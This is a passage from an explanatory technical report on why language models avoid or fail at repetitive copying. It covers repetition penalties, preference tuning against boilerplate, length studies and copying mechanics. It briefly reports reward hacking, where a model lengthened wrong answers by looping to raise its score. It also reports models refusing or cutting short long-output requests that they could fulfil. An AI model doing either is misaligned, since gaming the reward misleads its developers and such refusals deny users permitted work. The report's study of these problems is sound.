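Because of that exception, the loss does not penalize repeats that the training text contains. Suppose a document contains the sentence "I will not talk in class" twice, and the model has just read "I will not" for the second time. The true next token is "talk", which the loss leaves out of C even though it has occurred before. Training therefore raises the probability of "talk" and lowers that of "I", "will", "not", "in" and "class".

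The gradient shows how large the effect is. Suppose there is one unwanted token with probability q. The true token has probability p, and some other token has probability r. A training step then pushes their logits in proportion to these amounts:

- true token: 1 − p × (1 − αq/(1 − q))
- unwanted token: −(1 + α) × q
- other token: −r × (1 − αq/(1 − q))

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, in which the pushes are 1 − p, −q and −r. If p = 0.7, q = 0.2 and r = 0.1, ordinary training pushes the three logits by 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. Setting α to 1 changes these pushes to 0.475, −0.4 and −0.075. The true token then gains 0.875 on the unwanted token, up from 0.5, and 0.55 on the other token, up from 0.4. If the true token is a repeat, token-level unlikelihood training therefore widens its copy margin faster than ordinary training.

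The loss exempts a repeated token only at the step where the repeat occurs. At every other step it lowers the probability of earlier tokens, and the model could learn a general tendency to avoid them. In the Wikipedia articles that Welleck and colleagues used, 49% of words had already occurred within the preceding 128 words, so the loss often exempted a repeated word. But only 0.6% of the four-word runs in 100-word human continuations repeated an earlier run. The training text therefore gave the model many examples of correctly repeating a word but very few of correctly repeating a passage.

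Loops arise when a model continues its own output, so a loss computed on human text does not penalize them directly. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level loss. The model reads 50 tokens of a real article and writes 100 more with greedy decoding. A program marks every new token that is part of a repeated sequence, and the loss for each marked token is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave it.

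This version has no exception for correct repeats, because the exception in the token-level loss depends on knowing the true next token, and text the model has just generated has none. If the article quotes a song and the model correctly writes the chorus a second time, the loss lowers the probability of each repeated token, just as it would if the model were stuck in a loop. As written, the formula also counts repeats of any preceding text, so it would penalize a passage copied from the 50 tokens of the article too.

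The loss is also largest for the repeated tokens the model is most certain of. A repeated token with probability 0.05 adds about 0.05 to the loss, while one with probability 0.99 adds 4.6. Loops and good copies both consist mainly of very high-probability tokens, so the model's confidence does not help to distinguish them.

This could do only limited harm because about half the updates still used a loss on human text, which rewarded appropriate repetition, and the sequence-level stage lasted only 1,500 updates. The table shows the results for a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better.

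| Training | Repeated four-word runs, greedy decoding | Repeated four-word runs, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The same fine-tuning reduced repeated runs in a pretrained GPT-2 model from 50.6% to 4.2%. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both losses to the ordinary model in 82% of comparisons. Language researchers preferred it to nucleus sampling from the ordinary model in 83% of comparisons, and to a method that blocks repeated four-word runs in 74%. Welleck and colleagues had criticised such blocking because it removes repeats that occur naturally in human text, but their own sequence-level loss can also make those repeats less likely.

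Perplexity hardly changed, which suggests that the models still predicted the ordinary repeats in Wikipedia articles. But perplexity is a poor measure of verbatim copying, because long exact repeats are so rare in the test text that a model could become much worse at predicting them without affecting the average. The researchers did not test copying. The models also came before instruction training became common, so the experiments included no requests that could have taught a model when to repeat.

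### Hiding repeats from the model

Four years later, Li and colleagues argued that unlikelihood training and several other remedies all work by stopping the model from learning the repetition in its training text. To test this, they trained GPT-2 models with repetition dropout. When a run of words occurs more than once in a training text, this method often hides it from the model's attention, so the model has to predict the following words without it.

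On Wikipedia articles, hiding repeated tokens during training reduced the share of repeated two-token runs in greedy output from 47.1% to 9.8%. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it only to 38.3%. In the same comparison, token-level unlikelihood training reduced it to 36.8%, and Xu and colleagues' method, which penalises repeats in artificial loops, reduced it to 44.2%.

Repetition dropout made the model considerably worse at predicting text. Perplexity rose from 21.98 to 28.26, so the typical probability of the true next word fell by about 22%. Token-level unlikelihood training left perplexity almost unchanged at 21.93. Li and colleagues found that repeats are useful for predicting words connected with a text's subject. When they hid the earlier occurrences of such words from an ordinary GPT-2 model, it predicted them noticeably less well, while its predictions of grammatical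 words such as determiners and conjunctions did not change.

To copy, a model has to use earlier occurrences in this way. Repetition dropout could therefore leave a model less able to copy, whereas unlikelihood training may leave the ability intact and only make copying less likely. A better prompt might make copying more likely again, but it could not restore a skill that the model never learned. Li and colleagues did not measure copying, so the size of repetition dropout's effect on it is unknown.

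Their evidence doesn't fully support their claim that a single factor explains the other remedies. They also examined ScaleGrad, a method that penalises tokens that have already appeared. When they limited its penalty to words in repeated runs, about 19% of the text, the share of repeated two-token runs fell to 17.5%. When they penalised an equally large random selection instead, it fell to 23.0%. Penalising repeats worked better, but the random penalty achieved about four fifths of the same reduction.

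### Repetition penalties as rewards

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, often on mathematics problems with known answers. A program scores each answer, and the score can include a repetition penalty. In two published cases, the developers needed this penalty because models could raise another part of the score by repeating text.

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on problems from American school mathematics competitions. They wanted the model to reason briefly about problems it could solve and at greater length about those it could not. A correct answer earned 2 points if it was very short, falling to 1 near the length limit. A wrong answer lost 10 points if it was very short, but almost none near the limit. An answer that reached the limit also lost 10 points.

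After enough training, the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. This is reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the task better. The researchers treated the word "alternatively" as a sign that the model was trying another approach, and the model began to use it less often at the same time.

They responded by penalising repetition. A program checks the answer for 40-token runs that have already occurred in it and gives each token in the repeat a score of −0.05. The model then did better on the test problems and used fewer tokens. Penalising the repeated tokens worked better than a single deduction for the whole answer, presumably because it targeted the error more precisely.

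Rui, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with medical questions in *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification*. Their method, AdaThink-Med, rewards short answers to easy questions and longer attempts at hard questions that the model gets wrong. Llama-3.1-8B lengthened its wrong answers through repetition, so they added the penalty that Yeo and colleagues used. Qwen2.5-7B did not, and they trained it without the penalty. They could not explain the difference, and they list the Llama models' need for a penalty as a weakness of their method.

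The formula for the length reward may have encouraged loops. For a wrong answer to a hard question, the reward is

min(1, ρ × L / M − 1)

where L is the answer's length and M is the average length for hard questions. The factor ρ runs from 0.5 to 1 and is higher when the model was more certain of its tokens. A loop consists largely of near-certain tokens, so a long loop tends to have a ρ close to 1. It would earn the full length reward at twice the average length. An uncertain attempt with a ρ of 0.5 would have to be four times the average length to earn as much. This would help to explain why repetition paid, but not why only the Llama model took it up.

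In both projects the penalty had a narrow purpose. It would rarely have applied to text that belonged in the answer, because a mathematical argument or a medical explanation seldom needs to repeat 40 tokens exactly. The same rule would penalize the teacher's fifty lines, even though the repetition belongs in that answer.

"I will not talk in class" takes seven tokens if each word and the line break are one token each, so fifty lines take 350. The 40-token run that begins at the second line is identical to the one that begins at the first. Every token from the second line on belongs to a repeated run, so the rule penalises 343 of the 350 tokens, for a total of 17.15 points. The first six lines incur no penalty because they are too short to contain a repeated run of 40 tokens. With the seventh line, the penalty is 2.1 points, which already exceeds the largest possible reward for a correct answer.

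Whether this would teach a model to stop early depends on the rest of the score. Yeo and colleagues usually discounted the penalty by 1% per token, so each token was penalized mainly for repetition soon after it. At the start of the second line, the discounted penalties still to come add up to about 4.8 points. Finishing the task correctly earns 2 points, for a net score of about −2.8. Stopping after one line loses about 10 points, so the model would do better to finish.

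Either of two small changes would reverse this result, making stopping score higher than the correct answer. The first is to leave the penalty undiscounted, as Yeo and colleagues did in some runs. The correct answer would then score about −15, and stopping would again score about −10. The second is to keep the discount but give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, which is a common way to score mathematics. The correct answer would then score about −3.8, and stopping would score 0.

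These calculations concern a request that was not in the training data. Yeo and colleagues trained their models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Rui and colleagues trained and tested theirs on medical questions. Neither group asked the trained models to copy a text or repeat a line, so their results cannot show whether the penalty left the models averse to repetition.

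A simpler penalty would give a similar result without any threshold for long runs. Welleck and colleagues measured repetition as 1 minus the ratio of distinct runs to total runs, and a developer could subtract this measure from the reward. The fifty lines contain 348 runs of three tokens, of which only 7 are distinct, so a perfect answer would receive a penalty of 1 − 7/348, or 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. An answer with only three correct lines would receive 0.63, and fifty lines that each had entirely different wording would receive no penalty.

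Both penalties apply only to repetition within the answer, so the 40-token rule would penalise a contract copied from the prompt only if a long clause recurs in the contract itself. These penalties therefore mainly threaten copying when the text contains repeated lines, refrains or records.

### Penalties that depend on the task

A developer can avoid much of this harm by making the repetition penalty depend on the task. Reinforcement learning makes this easy in principle, because the developer chooses the prompts and can score each type differently. For example, the penalty could apply to mathematics problems but not to requests for repeated lines, so that the model could learn to avoid loops in mathematics and still repeat a sentence when asked.

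This works only if the model distinguishes the two situations. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, provide some evidence that it may not, though they studied length, not repetition. The HAPO method rewards a model for solving a problem in fewer tokens than before. They used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model only on mathematics, but the model's answers also became 27% shorter on science questions and 34% shorter on programming.

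The length reward caused only part of this change. A version of the model trained only for correct answers also wrote shorter answers in both subjects. Compared with that version, HAPO shortened the science answers by a further 12% and the programming answers by 10%. The brevity learned from mathematics had spread to other subjects, but in a weaker form. If an aversion to repetition spread the same way, exempting copying prompts from the penalty would reduce the harm without removing it. Including copying prompts in training and rewarding exact copies would be safer, because the model would get direct practice in recognizing when repetition is wanted.

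HAPO also illustrates a way of fitting the score to the request. It does not set one length limit for all problems. For each problem it records h, the length of the shortest correct answer the model has found so far, and compares a new answer of length L with it:

f = cos(π/2 × L/h)

The angle is capped at π, so f falls from 1 for a very short answer to 0 at L = h, and stays at −1 once L reaches 2h. A correct answer scores 1 + f, but never less than 0.3. A wrong answer scores f if f is negative and 0 otherwise. Making a wrong answer shorter than h therefore doesn't raise its score, and every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

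Huang and colleagues applied this formula to mathematics, but it also works for a repeated line if the program checks answers by exact match. The shortest correct answer to the teacher's request is 350 tokens long. The table compares the HAPO score with the two repetition penalties for several possible answers. The penalties are amounts to subtract, and the 40-token penalty is the total before any discount.

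| Answer to the request for fifty lines | Penalty of 1 minus the distinct share | 40-token penalty | HAPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty correct lines | 0.98 | 17.15 | 1 |
| Three correct lines, then nothing | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Sixty-four identical lines | 0.98 | 22.05 | −0.43 |
| Fifty lines of the same length, all worded differently | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both repetition penalties score the answer with fifty different wordings, which ignores the request, above the correct one. The HAPO score ranks the correct answer highest and the overrun lowest. It discourages loops because they are longer than necessary, so there is no need to classify a repeated phrase as a fault or not.

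Correctness can also decide whether a penalty applies at all. In early trials of AdaThink-Med, Rui and colleagues penalised long answers even when the model had solved a hard question. The model left out reasoning it needed, and its accuracy on difficult questions fell sharply. They then removed the length penalty for correct answers to hard questions. A developer could similarly penalise repetition only in wrong answers. Fifty correct lines would then keep their full reward, while a loop that prevented the model from reaching an answer would still be penalised. However, this rule would also excuse a loop in the middle of reasoning that later reached the right answer.

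Such scores need a program that can recognise a correct answer. Copying is one of the easiest tasks to check, since the program only has to compare the output with the source character by character. A letter or a summary has no single correct wording, so developers rely largely on preference data for such tasks.

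## Preferences against boilerplate

The judgements used in preference tuning may reflect a dislike of boilerplate, standard text reused with little or no change, such as a licence notice or disclaimer. If training turns this dislike into a general tendency, a model may avoid or shorten boilerplate even when the user asks for it.

Raters may dislike boilerplate for three reasons, and training on each could affect different requests. They may be tired of a stock phrase, such as "voice barely above a whisper" in a story. Training against the phrase could spoil a copy of any text that contains it. They may object to an answer that restates what the user already has, such as a full reprint of a program after one line has changed. Training against restatement could spoil any copy from the prompt. Or they may see no value in long mechanical output. Training against such output could spoil the teacher's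 fifty lines and any long table.

### How a taste could become a tendency

Many developers first train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a reward model scores one answer 2 points above another, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer is 88%. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices, and the scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

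Both methods take the prompt into account, but the data may do little to teach a model when repetition is wanted. Suppose the answers in 1,000 pairs differ mainly in how repetitive they are, and only 10 of the prompts ask for repetition. A reward model that always scores the more repetitive answer lower can predict 990 of the choices correctly, and learning the exception would improve its predictions for only the other 10.

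### How raters and judges score repetition

In the study by Weidmann and colleagues, human raters preferred text generated with the DRY penalty to text generated with no penalty when they judged how well it avoided loops, but not when they judged fluency. Asking raters about overall quality may therefore give a weaker signal against repetition than asking them directly about loops.

Model judges often follow a written rubric. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, uses a rubric that lists "response repetition" as a fault. This covers needless repeats of a sentence, conclusion or structure, but exempts necessary repetition in a list "when the items differ substantively". The teacher's fifty lines are identical, so the exemption does not apply. A judge could still decide that the repetition is necessary because the user requested it.

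Reward models tend to give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful the answers are, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a similar bias towards verbose answers and lists. One of the benchmarks used in *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models for a preference for needlessly detailed or repetitive answers. Training on such scores should make a model pad its answers rather than cut a list short.

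Attempts to correct reward models' bias towards long answers can overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found some length-related bias in every reward model it tested. An older model favoured long answers, while some newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, favoured concise wrong answers over correct ones. The correction had apparently created a bias against length in general, not just padding. This is good evidence that a trained preference can spread beyond the cases it was meant for, but it concerns only the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of language models trained on them.

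These measurements concern unrequested repetition. A direct test would show a judge the same fifty lines twice, once in answer to the teacher's request and once in answer to a question about classroom discipline. A good judge would mark them down only in the second case. There appears to be no published test of this kind.

### Preference tuning against loops

Preference tuning can make a model loop less. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, Wang, Zou and Min (2025) describe a system that explains the program code behind bank transactions. Their model fell into loops on three tasks. For each task, they paired correct answers with answers that repeated a line 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, then trained the model on the pairs with DPO.

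| Task | Looping answers before DPO | Looping answers after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing out business rules | 13–30% | 0% |
| Listing the methods a program calls | 60% | 2% |
| Writing code for a flowchart | 45% | 0% |

Each task had only 25 to 30 test cases. Since 2% of 25 cases is half a case, the 2% figure must be an average over several runs or an error. The improvement is still large. A presence penalty of 1.2, a common decoding penalty, stopped the loops only in the business rules task, so preference tuning worked better on the other two tasks.

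DPO acts where two answers diverge, because any opening text they share cancels out of the comparison. In one published pair, both answers list the same four methods. The preferred answer then names a fifth, while the rejected one repeats the fourth. Training therefore makes the repeat less probable at the point where a loop would begin. Pairs with only two repetitions brought the loop rates down to between 5% and 8%.

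However, the model may not have learned a general aversion to repetition. The prompt for the method lists includes an instruction to name each call only once, so the model also learned from the pairs to follow that instruction. In the flowchart task, the published preferred answer repeats the closing word "endif" on consecutive lines where the code requires it, so the training data included some correct repetition. Wang and colleagues did not test the tuned models on requests for repetition.

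### Antislop

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) trained models to avoid stock phrases. They had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction and compared how often words and phrases appeared in that fiction and in human writing. Gemma-3-12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. They put the most overused patterns on a list for suppression.

Their sampler enforces the list while the model writes. When a listed phrase appears, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), and draws again. The strength s ranges from 0 (no effect) to 1 (effectively a ban). With long lists, backtracking reduced generation speed by 69% to 96%.

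To avoid this drawback, they also developed a training method called final token preference optimization (FTPO). Each training example stops just before a listed phrase would begin. It pairs the phrase's first token, such as "Elara", with several acceptable alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". Training raises each alternative's logit relative to the rejected token's until it leads by a set margin. Other terms in the loss keep the logits for the rest of the vocabulary close to their original values.

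The table compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma-3-12B, using the same pairs. Models judged the writing, and the diversity score measures variety of vocabulary.

| Training and list size | Reduction in listed patterns | Writing quality (of 100) | Long-story score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
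| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

Training against stock phrases is different from training against repetition, and it can even cause repetitive loops. When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled the cut-off at the margin, the model produced 98% fewer of the listed patterns, but its output degenerated into single words repeated over and over.

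With normal settings, FTPO lowered the logits of rejected tokens by 3.9 on average and raised those of the alternatives by 1.2. The combined shift of about 5 logits is more than three times Qwen's recommended presence penalty. If the shift were just as large when a user asked for the phrase, it would spoil any copy in which the correct token led the alternatives by less than about 5 logits.

To test whether a model could still use a suppressed phrase on request, Paech and colleagues asked for a 500-word story containing the phrase exactly three times. With its strength set to 0.4, their sampler removed 90% of the listed patterns from ordinary writing but fully permitted them when the prompt asked for them.

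This result suggests that an explicit request has a strong effect. A strength of 0.4 divides a token's probability by 10,000, equivalent to subtracting 9.2 from its logit. The requested phrases appeared anyway, so they probably had very wide margins, although a story also gives the model several chances to fit a phrase in.

Experiments have shown that preference training can suppress a pattern in ordinary writing. The claim that it also makes a model disobey explicit requests is an inference, and the test in *Antislop* counts against it. However, that test involved using a short phrase three times, which is much easier than copying a contract or writing fifty identical lines. FTPO also has safeguards against side effects that ordinary preference tuning lacks.

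### Placeholders, ellipses and refusals

Users report behaviour that looks like a dislike of mechanical output, and they often call it laziness. A model asked for a complete program may return only the changed function, with the comment "rest unchanged". Asked for a list of fifty items, it may stop after five with "and so on", or decline to write something so long.

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, tried to measure laziness with three prompts. GPT-4o gave five items when asked for eight, and 326 words when asked for 1,000. When also told to be exhaustive, it wrote 988 words, so it could produce about the requested length. But Ma and Liu also raised the temperature from 0 to about 0.7 for the second attempt, so the added instruction may not explain the whole increase. Three prompts are also too few to estimate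 how common the problem is.

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides much more data. It tested 26 models on 10,800 tasks in English and Chinese, with requested lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. The tasks were questions, summaries, reasoning problems and creative writing. The table shows the average output length for English prompts that asked for an exact length, calculated from the published deviations.

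| Model | 1,024 words requested | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 950 | 1,110 | 1,020 | 980 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,200 | 1,680 | 1,880 | 1,640 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 890 | 1,580 | 2,620 | 4,260 |
| o3-mini | 1,080 | 2,190 | 4,260 | 1,640 |

GPT-4o wrote about 1,000 words whether the user asked for 1,024 or 8,192. This looks like a habitual answer length. Writing essays and stories isn't mechanical, so a dislike of repetition isn't needed to explain the result. The same habit would cut short a long list or a copied document.

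By contrast, o3-mini met the 4,096-word target almost exactly, then wrote less than half as much when asked for twice the length. The main reason was refusal. Zhang and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "exceeds the capacity". They counted matching answers under 100 words as direct refusals and longer ones as refusals with an attempt. Refusals of both kinds were negligible for targets up to 1,024 words, but at 8,192 they made up more than 10% of answers on average and close to half for o3-mini and o1-mini. Since o3-mini could write at least 4,000 words, inability doesn't explain refusals that produce almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suspect they are a side effect of safety training.

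Their search would miss a model that silently shortens its answer, and it did not cover placeholders in code. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may behave differently.

### Length limits, cost and human shorthand

A limit on output length could explain some short answers, but not one that ends normally after "rest unchanged". An answer cut off by the limit usually breaks off in the middle, and the program records the limit as the reason for stopping. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark on formatting errors, counts such cases for code and other text with a limit of 7,168 tokens. The limit cut off 12.3% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers, including 26.1% of those in the programming language Go, but less than 1% for the other models.

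Zhang and colleagues also asked models for as much text as their stated limits allowed, up to 32,768 words. Most of the models that fell short stopped well before their limits. Only Gemini-2.0-Flash and the Qwen models had limits too low for the request. The researchers removed outputs with repeated content from this test, so it does not measure how well a model repeats a line.

Some models fell short of the target length because they lacked a plan. Zhang and colleagues wrote outlines resembling a table of contents for 8,192-word creative tasks and gave them to four models. GPT-4o mini's average deviation from the target length fell from 85% to 16%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 68% to 9%, so these models were able to write long texts. But an outline also supplies ideas for what to write next, which a model copying a contract doesn't need.

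Cost gives developers a reason to favour short answers. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) presents a method for making models more concise without training them. On 330 questions and three small models, the method cut the number of generated tokens by 47.6%, while the average quality score fell only from 8.42 to 8.04. The average programming answer shrank from 784 tokens to 300. The paper doesn't show that any developer has trained a model to leave out requested text. Pressure for brevity is also hard to distinguish from pressure against repetition, because a penalty on length can affect repetition, and vice versa. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty on repeated three-token runs to HAPO, the answers became shorter and less accurate.

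Models may also have learned to abbreviate by imitating human writing. Programmers often write "rest unchanged" when they show each other a correction, and writers end obvious lists with "and so on". A model could pick up these habits in pretraining, before it is trained on raters' preferences.

LIFEBench provides some evidence that short answers begin in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues gave four models that had no post-training a few examples of how to answer, then asked for 8,192 words. The models' answers averaged between 567 and 1,090 words, and 5% to 21% were refusals of some kind. The versions with post-training came closer to the target, so post-training as a whole seems to have made these models write more when asked for a long text, even if it made refusals more common in models such as o3-mini. But the examples in the prompt may have encouraged short answers, and the experiment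 did not count placeholders or ellipses.

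## Why repetitive text is hard to copy

Models can fail to repeat text even when nothing discourages repetition. Many places in a repetitive text look alike, and a model that confuses two of them may skip a passage, write it twice or stop at the wrong point. This is the strongest rival to the claim that an aversion to repetition causes the failures. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they predict trouble with the same texts.

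### Copying by context and by position

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads. Some, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If the prompt contains "the grey heron nests early" and the model has just written "the grey", an induction head makes "heron" more probable. Other heads, called copy suppression heads, lower the probability of repeats.

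Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, call this context-based copying. The alternative is position-based copying, in which the model works out how many tokens it has written and retrieves the next one by its position in the source.

The difference matters when part of the source repeats. Suppose the source is 4 7 4 7 4 7 2, and the model has written 4 7 4 7. The next digit should be 4, but "4 7" occurs three times in the source, followed by 4, 4 and 2. Matching a longer sequence doesn't help, because even the whole copy so far matches two places, one followed by 4 and the other by 2. If the model picks the wrong one, it writes 2 and ends two digits short. The model can also make the copy too long. After 4 7 4 7 4 7 the next digit should be 2, but two of the three matches for "4 7" are followed by 4, so the model may write another 4.

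Position-based copying avoids this ambiguity but is harder for a transformer to learn. Most leading models encode position with RoPE (rotary position embedding), which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens. A head can easily learn to attend to the token 10 places back. In a copy, however, the right distance depends on the length of the source, so the model has to determine that length before it can find the right token. If three tokens separate the source from the copy, each copied token is 10 places after its original when the source has 7 tokens, and 703 places after when the source has 700.

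The teacher's fifty lines raise a similar problem. The text around the end of line 31 is the same as the text around the end of line 50, so the model needs an accurate count to stop in the right place. Without one, it could stop at line 31 or continue to line 64 even if it had no aversion to repetition.

### Tests of leading models

From 11 to 14 June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on sources with many repeated parts. To make a nested string, for example, they started with one binary digit and repeatedly replaced the string with two copies of itself separated by a random digit, so 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. They also asked the models to turn lists of simulated sensor readings into Python lists. The readings repeated every 2 to 10 numbers, so a list of 500 could be the same ten numbers repeated fifty times.

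*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a similar study. It tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the largest Qwen3.5 model on strings of lowercase letters. Some strings were random, some consisted of long blocks of a repeated letter, and some contained only one letter.

| Study | Source | Length | Strings or lists per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Nested binary strings | 128 to 4,095 symbols | 250 |
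| Wen and colleagues | Strings of about 95% "a" and 5% "b" | 128 to 4,095 symbols | 250 |
| Wen and colleagues | Periodic number lists | 200 to 500 numbers | 200 |
| Guo and colleagues | Random letters | 30 to 3,000 letters | 250 |
| Guo and colleagues | Blocks averaging about 100 identical letters | 30 to 3,000 letters | 250 |
| Guo and colleagues | One letter throughout | 30 to 3,000 letters | 250 |

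All five models in the first study failed on a substantial share of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the sources grew longer, often to well below 50%. The scoring ignored some formatting differences, such as code fences around a list, so most of the failures were errors in the sequence itself. Wen and colleagues also chose symbols that each model reads as single tokens, which rules out confusion over how the text divides into tokens. Both papers report the leading models' scores only in charts, without exact figures.

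To separate the effect of repetition from that of length, Wen and colleagues ran another test in which every string had 1,000 letters. They repeated a block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters, each "a" or "b", and then flipped individual letters at random. More flips left fewer exact repeats. With a ten-letter block, flipping 2% of the letters left about 82% of the blocks intact, while flipping 10% left about 35%. They gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus 50 strings to copy at each of 16 settings. For all three models and all four block lengths, accuracy fell as more blocks survived.

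Guo and colleagues found that the models copied random strings almost perfectly but often failed on repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 wrote far too many letters in one recorded case, too few in another and nothing in a third. In total, it gave empty answers for 69 of the strings of one letter (28%), 43 of the strings of blocks (17%) and none of the random strings.

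When a string repeats a single letter, context is almost useless for tracking how much has been copied. In one tokenizer used by OpenAI, 300 b's become 75 copies of the token "bbbb". After the model has written all 75, an induction head that matches only the last token finds 148 earlier occurrences followed by another "bbbb", 74 in the source and 74 in the copy. Only one other occurrence, the last in the source, is followed by the end of the string. Context matching alone would therefore make the model continue past the correct length.

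### Overruns, early stops and decoding settings

Losing their place or an aversion to repetition could explain the models' lower accuracy on repetitive strings, since both would do more damage to a string that contains more repetition. The type of error is better evidence of the cause than accuracy alone.

A trained aversion to writing "b" again should make a model stop too soon, not continue past the end as it does in an overrun. A repetition penalty that covers the prompt could cause an overrun, but Guo and colleagues switched it off for Qwen3.5. The overruns therefore fit much better with the model losing its place.

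An early stop fits both explanations. The model may have misjudged how much of the string was left, or a pressure against repetition may have made the end marker more probable. Guo and colleagues report a total only for the empty answers, so it is unknown how often the model overran compared with how often it stopped early. But they published the recorded answers, so other researchers could count both kinds of error.

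The empty answers are harder to explain, since a model can't lose its place before it starts copying. They might come from a learned tendency to avoid such requests, from a long run of identical tokens changing how the model processes the prompt, or from a fault in the serving software. These models copy random strings almost perfectly, so they have no general tendency to avoid reproducing text from the prompt.

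A presence penalty may have affected the Qwen results. Guo and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 through Ollama at temperature 0, but they do not mention a presence penalty. The default settings in Ollama's *qwen3.5:0.8b* include a penalty of 1.5, but those in its *qwen3.5:122b* include none, so it is unclear whether the study's 397-billion-parameter model had one. Doubleword, which hosts the same model, applies 1.5 by default to prevent endless repetition. Qwen also used 1.5 in language benchmarks of a much smaller version, according to DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 2B*.

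Wen and colleagues do not mention penalties. They ran Qwen3.6-Plus through an API with its reasoning mode off, and Qwen's API reference lists a default presence penalty for the earlier Qwen3.5 models in that mode.

A presence penalty of 1.5 could cause only some of these errors. In a string of one repeated token, the penalty lowers the token's logit by 1.5 once the token has appeared. A copy at temperature 0 would therefore stop early if the token's lead over the end marker, before the penalty, fell below 1.5 logits. The penalty could not cause an overrun, because it makes stopping more likely. It could not cause an empty answer, because it applies only to tokens the model has already generated. Once both symbols of a binary string have appeared, the penalty lowers their logits equally, so it cannot make the model confuse them.

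Qwen's early stops are therefore weak evidence for either explanation until someone repeats the test with the presence penalty set to 0. But the other leading models failed on repetitive strings too.

These scores are for models available in June 2026. Alibaba Cloud's *DashScope API Reference* now lists Qwen3.7, Qwen3.8 and Qwen4-Max, which neither study tested. Several of the tested models also had reasoning mode off or set low. A model that first works out the string's length might do better.

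### Models trained only to copy

Small models trained only to copy give clearer evidence, because their errors cannot come from an aversion learned through preference tuning or training against loops.

Wen and colleagues trained such models on random binary strings of 1 to 100 digits. The models copied new random strings perfectly but did poorly on strings where one digit was much more common than the other. Context-based copying would produce this pattern. In a random string of 100 binary digits, a stretch of ten digits has roughly a 90% chance of occurring only once, so matching it usually leads the model to the right place. If 95% of the digits are the same, about 60% of ten-digit stretches contain only that digit, and matching one of them is almost no help in finding the right place.

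When the researchers trained models on the uneven strings instead, the models copied every tested type of string almost perfectly up to the training length. Models with standard position encodings such as RoPE still failed on longer strings.

Wen and colleagues examined the attention of a two-layer RoPE model on a string of 100 digits that it had copied wrongly. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the source, which could help the model measure its position, and some followed an induction-head pattern. In the second layer, the head attended to the right digit but also, at regular intervals, to wrong digits nearby. On strings longer than those in training, the attention to the markers broke down.

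Wen and colleagues conclude that the model mixes the two methods, and that large models probably do the same. This would explain why both length and repetition reduce accuracy. However, attention maps only show which tokens a head draws on, so they don't establish which tokens caused the error. The researchers also did not examine the internals of the leading models, so their conclusion about those models is conjecture.

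A theorem in the same paper shows that no single-layer transformer can copy every binary string of up to five digits if its position encoding depends only on the distance between tokens. The distance to the right digit depends on the source's length, so to copy by position, a single layer would have to determine the length and retrieve the digit in the same step. Two layers with RoPE are enough, because the first can measure positions relative to the markers and the second can use those positions to retrieve the digit. Leading models have many more than two layers, so the single-layer limit does not apply to them. The theorem suggests that the problem is what training teaches them, since a network that can copy exists but training does not reliably find it.

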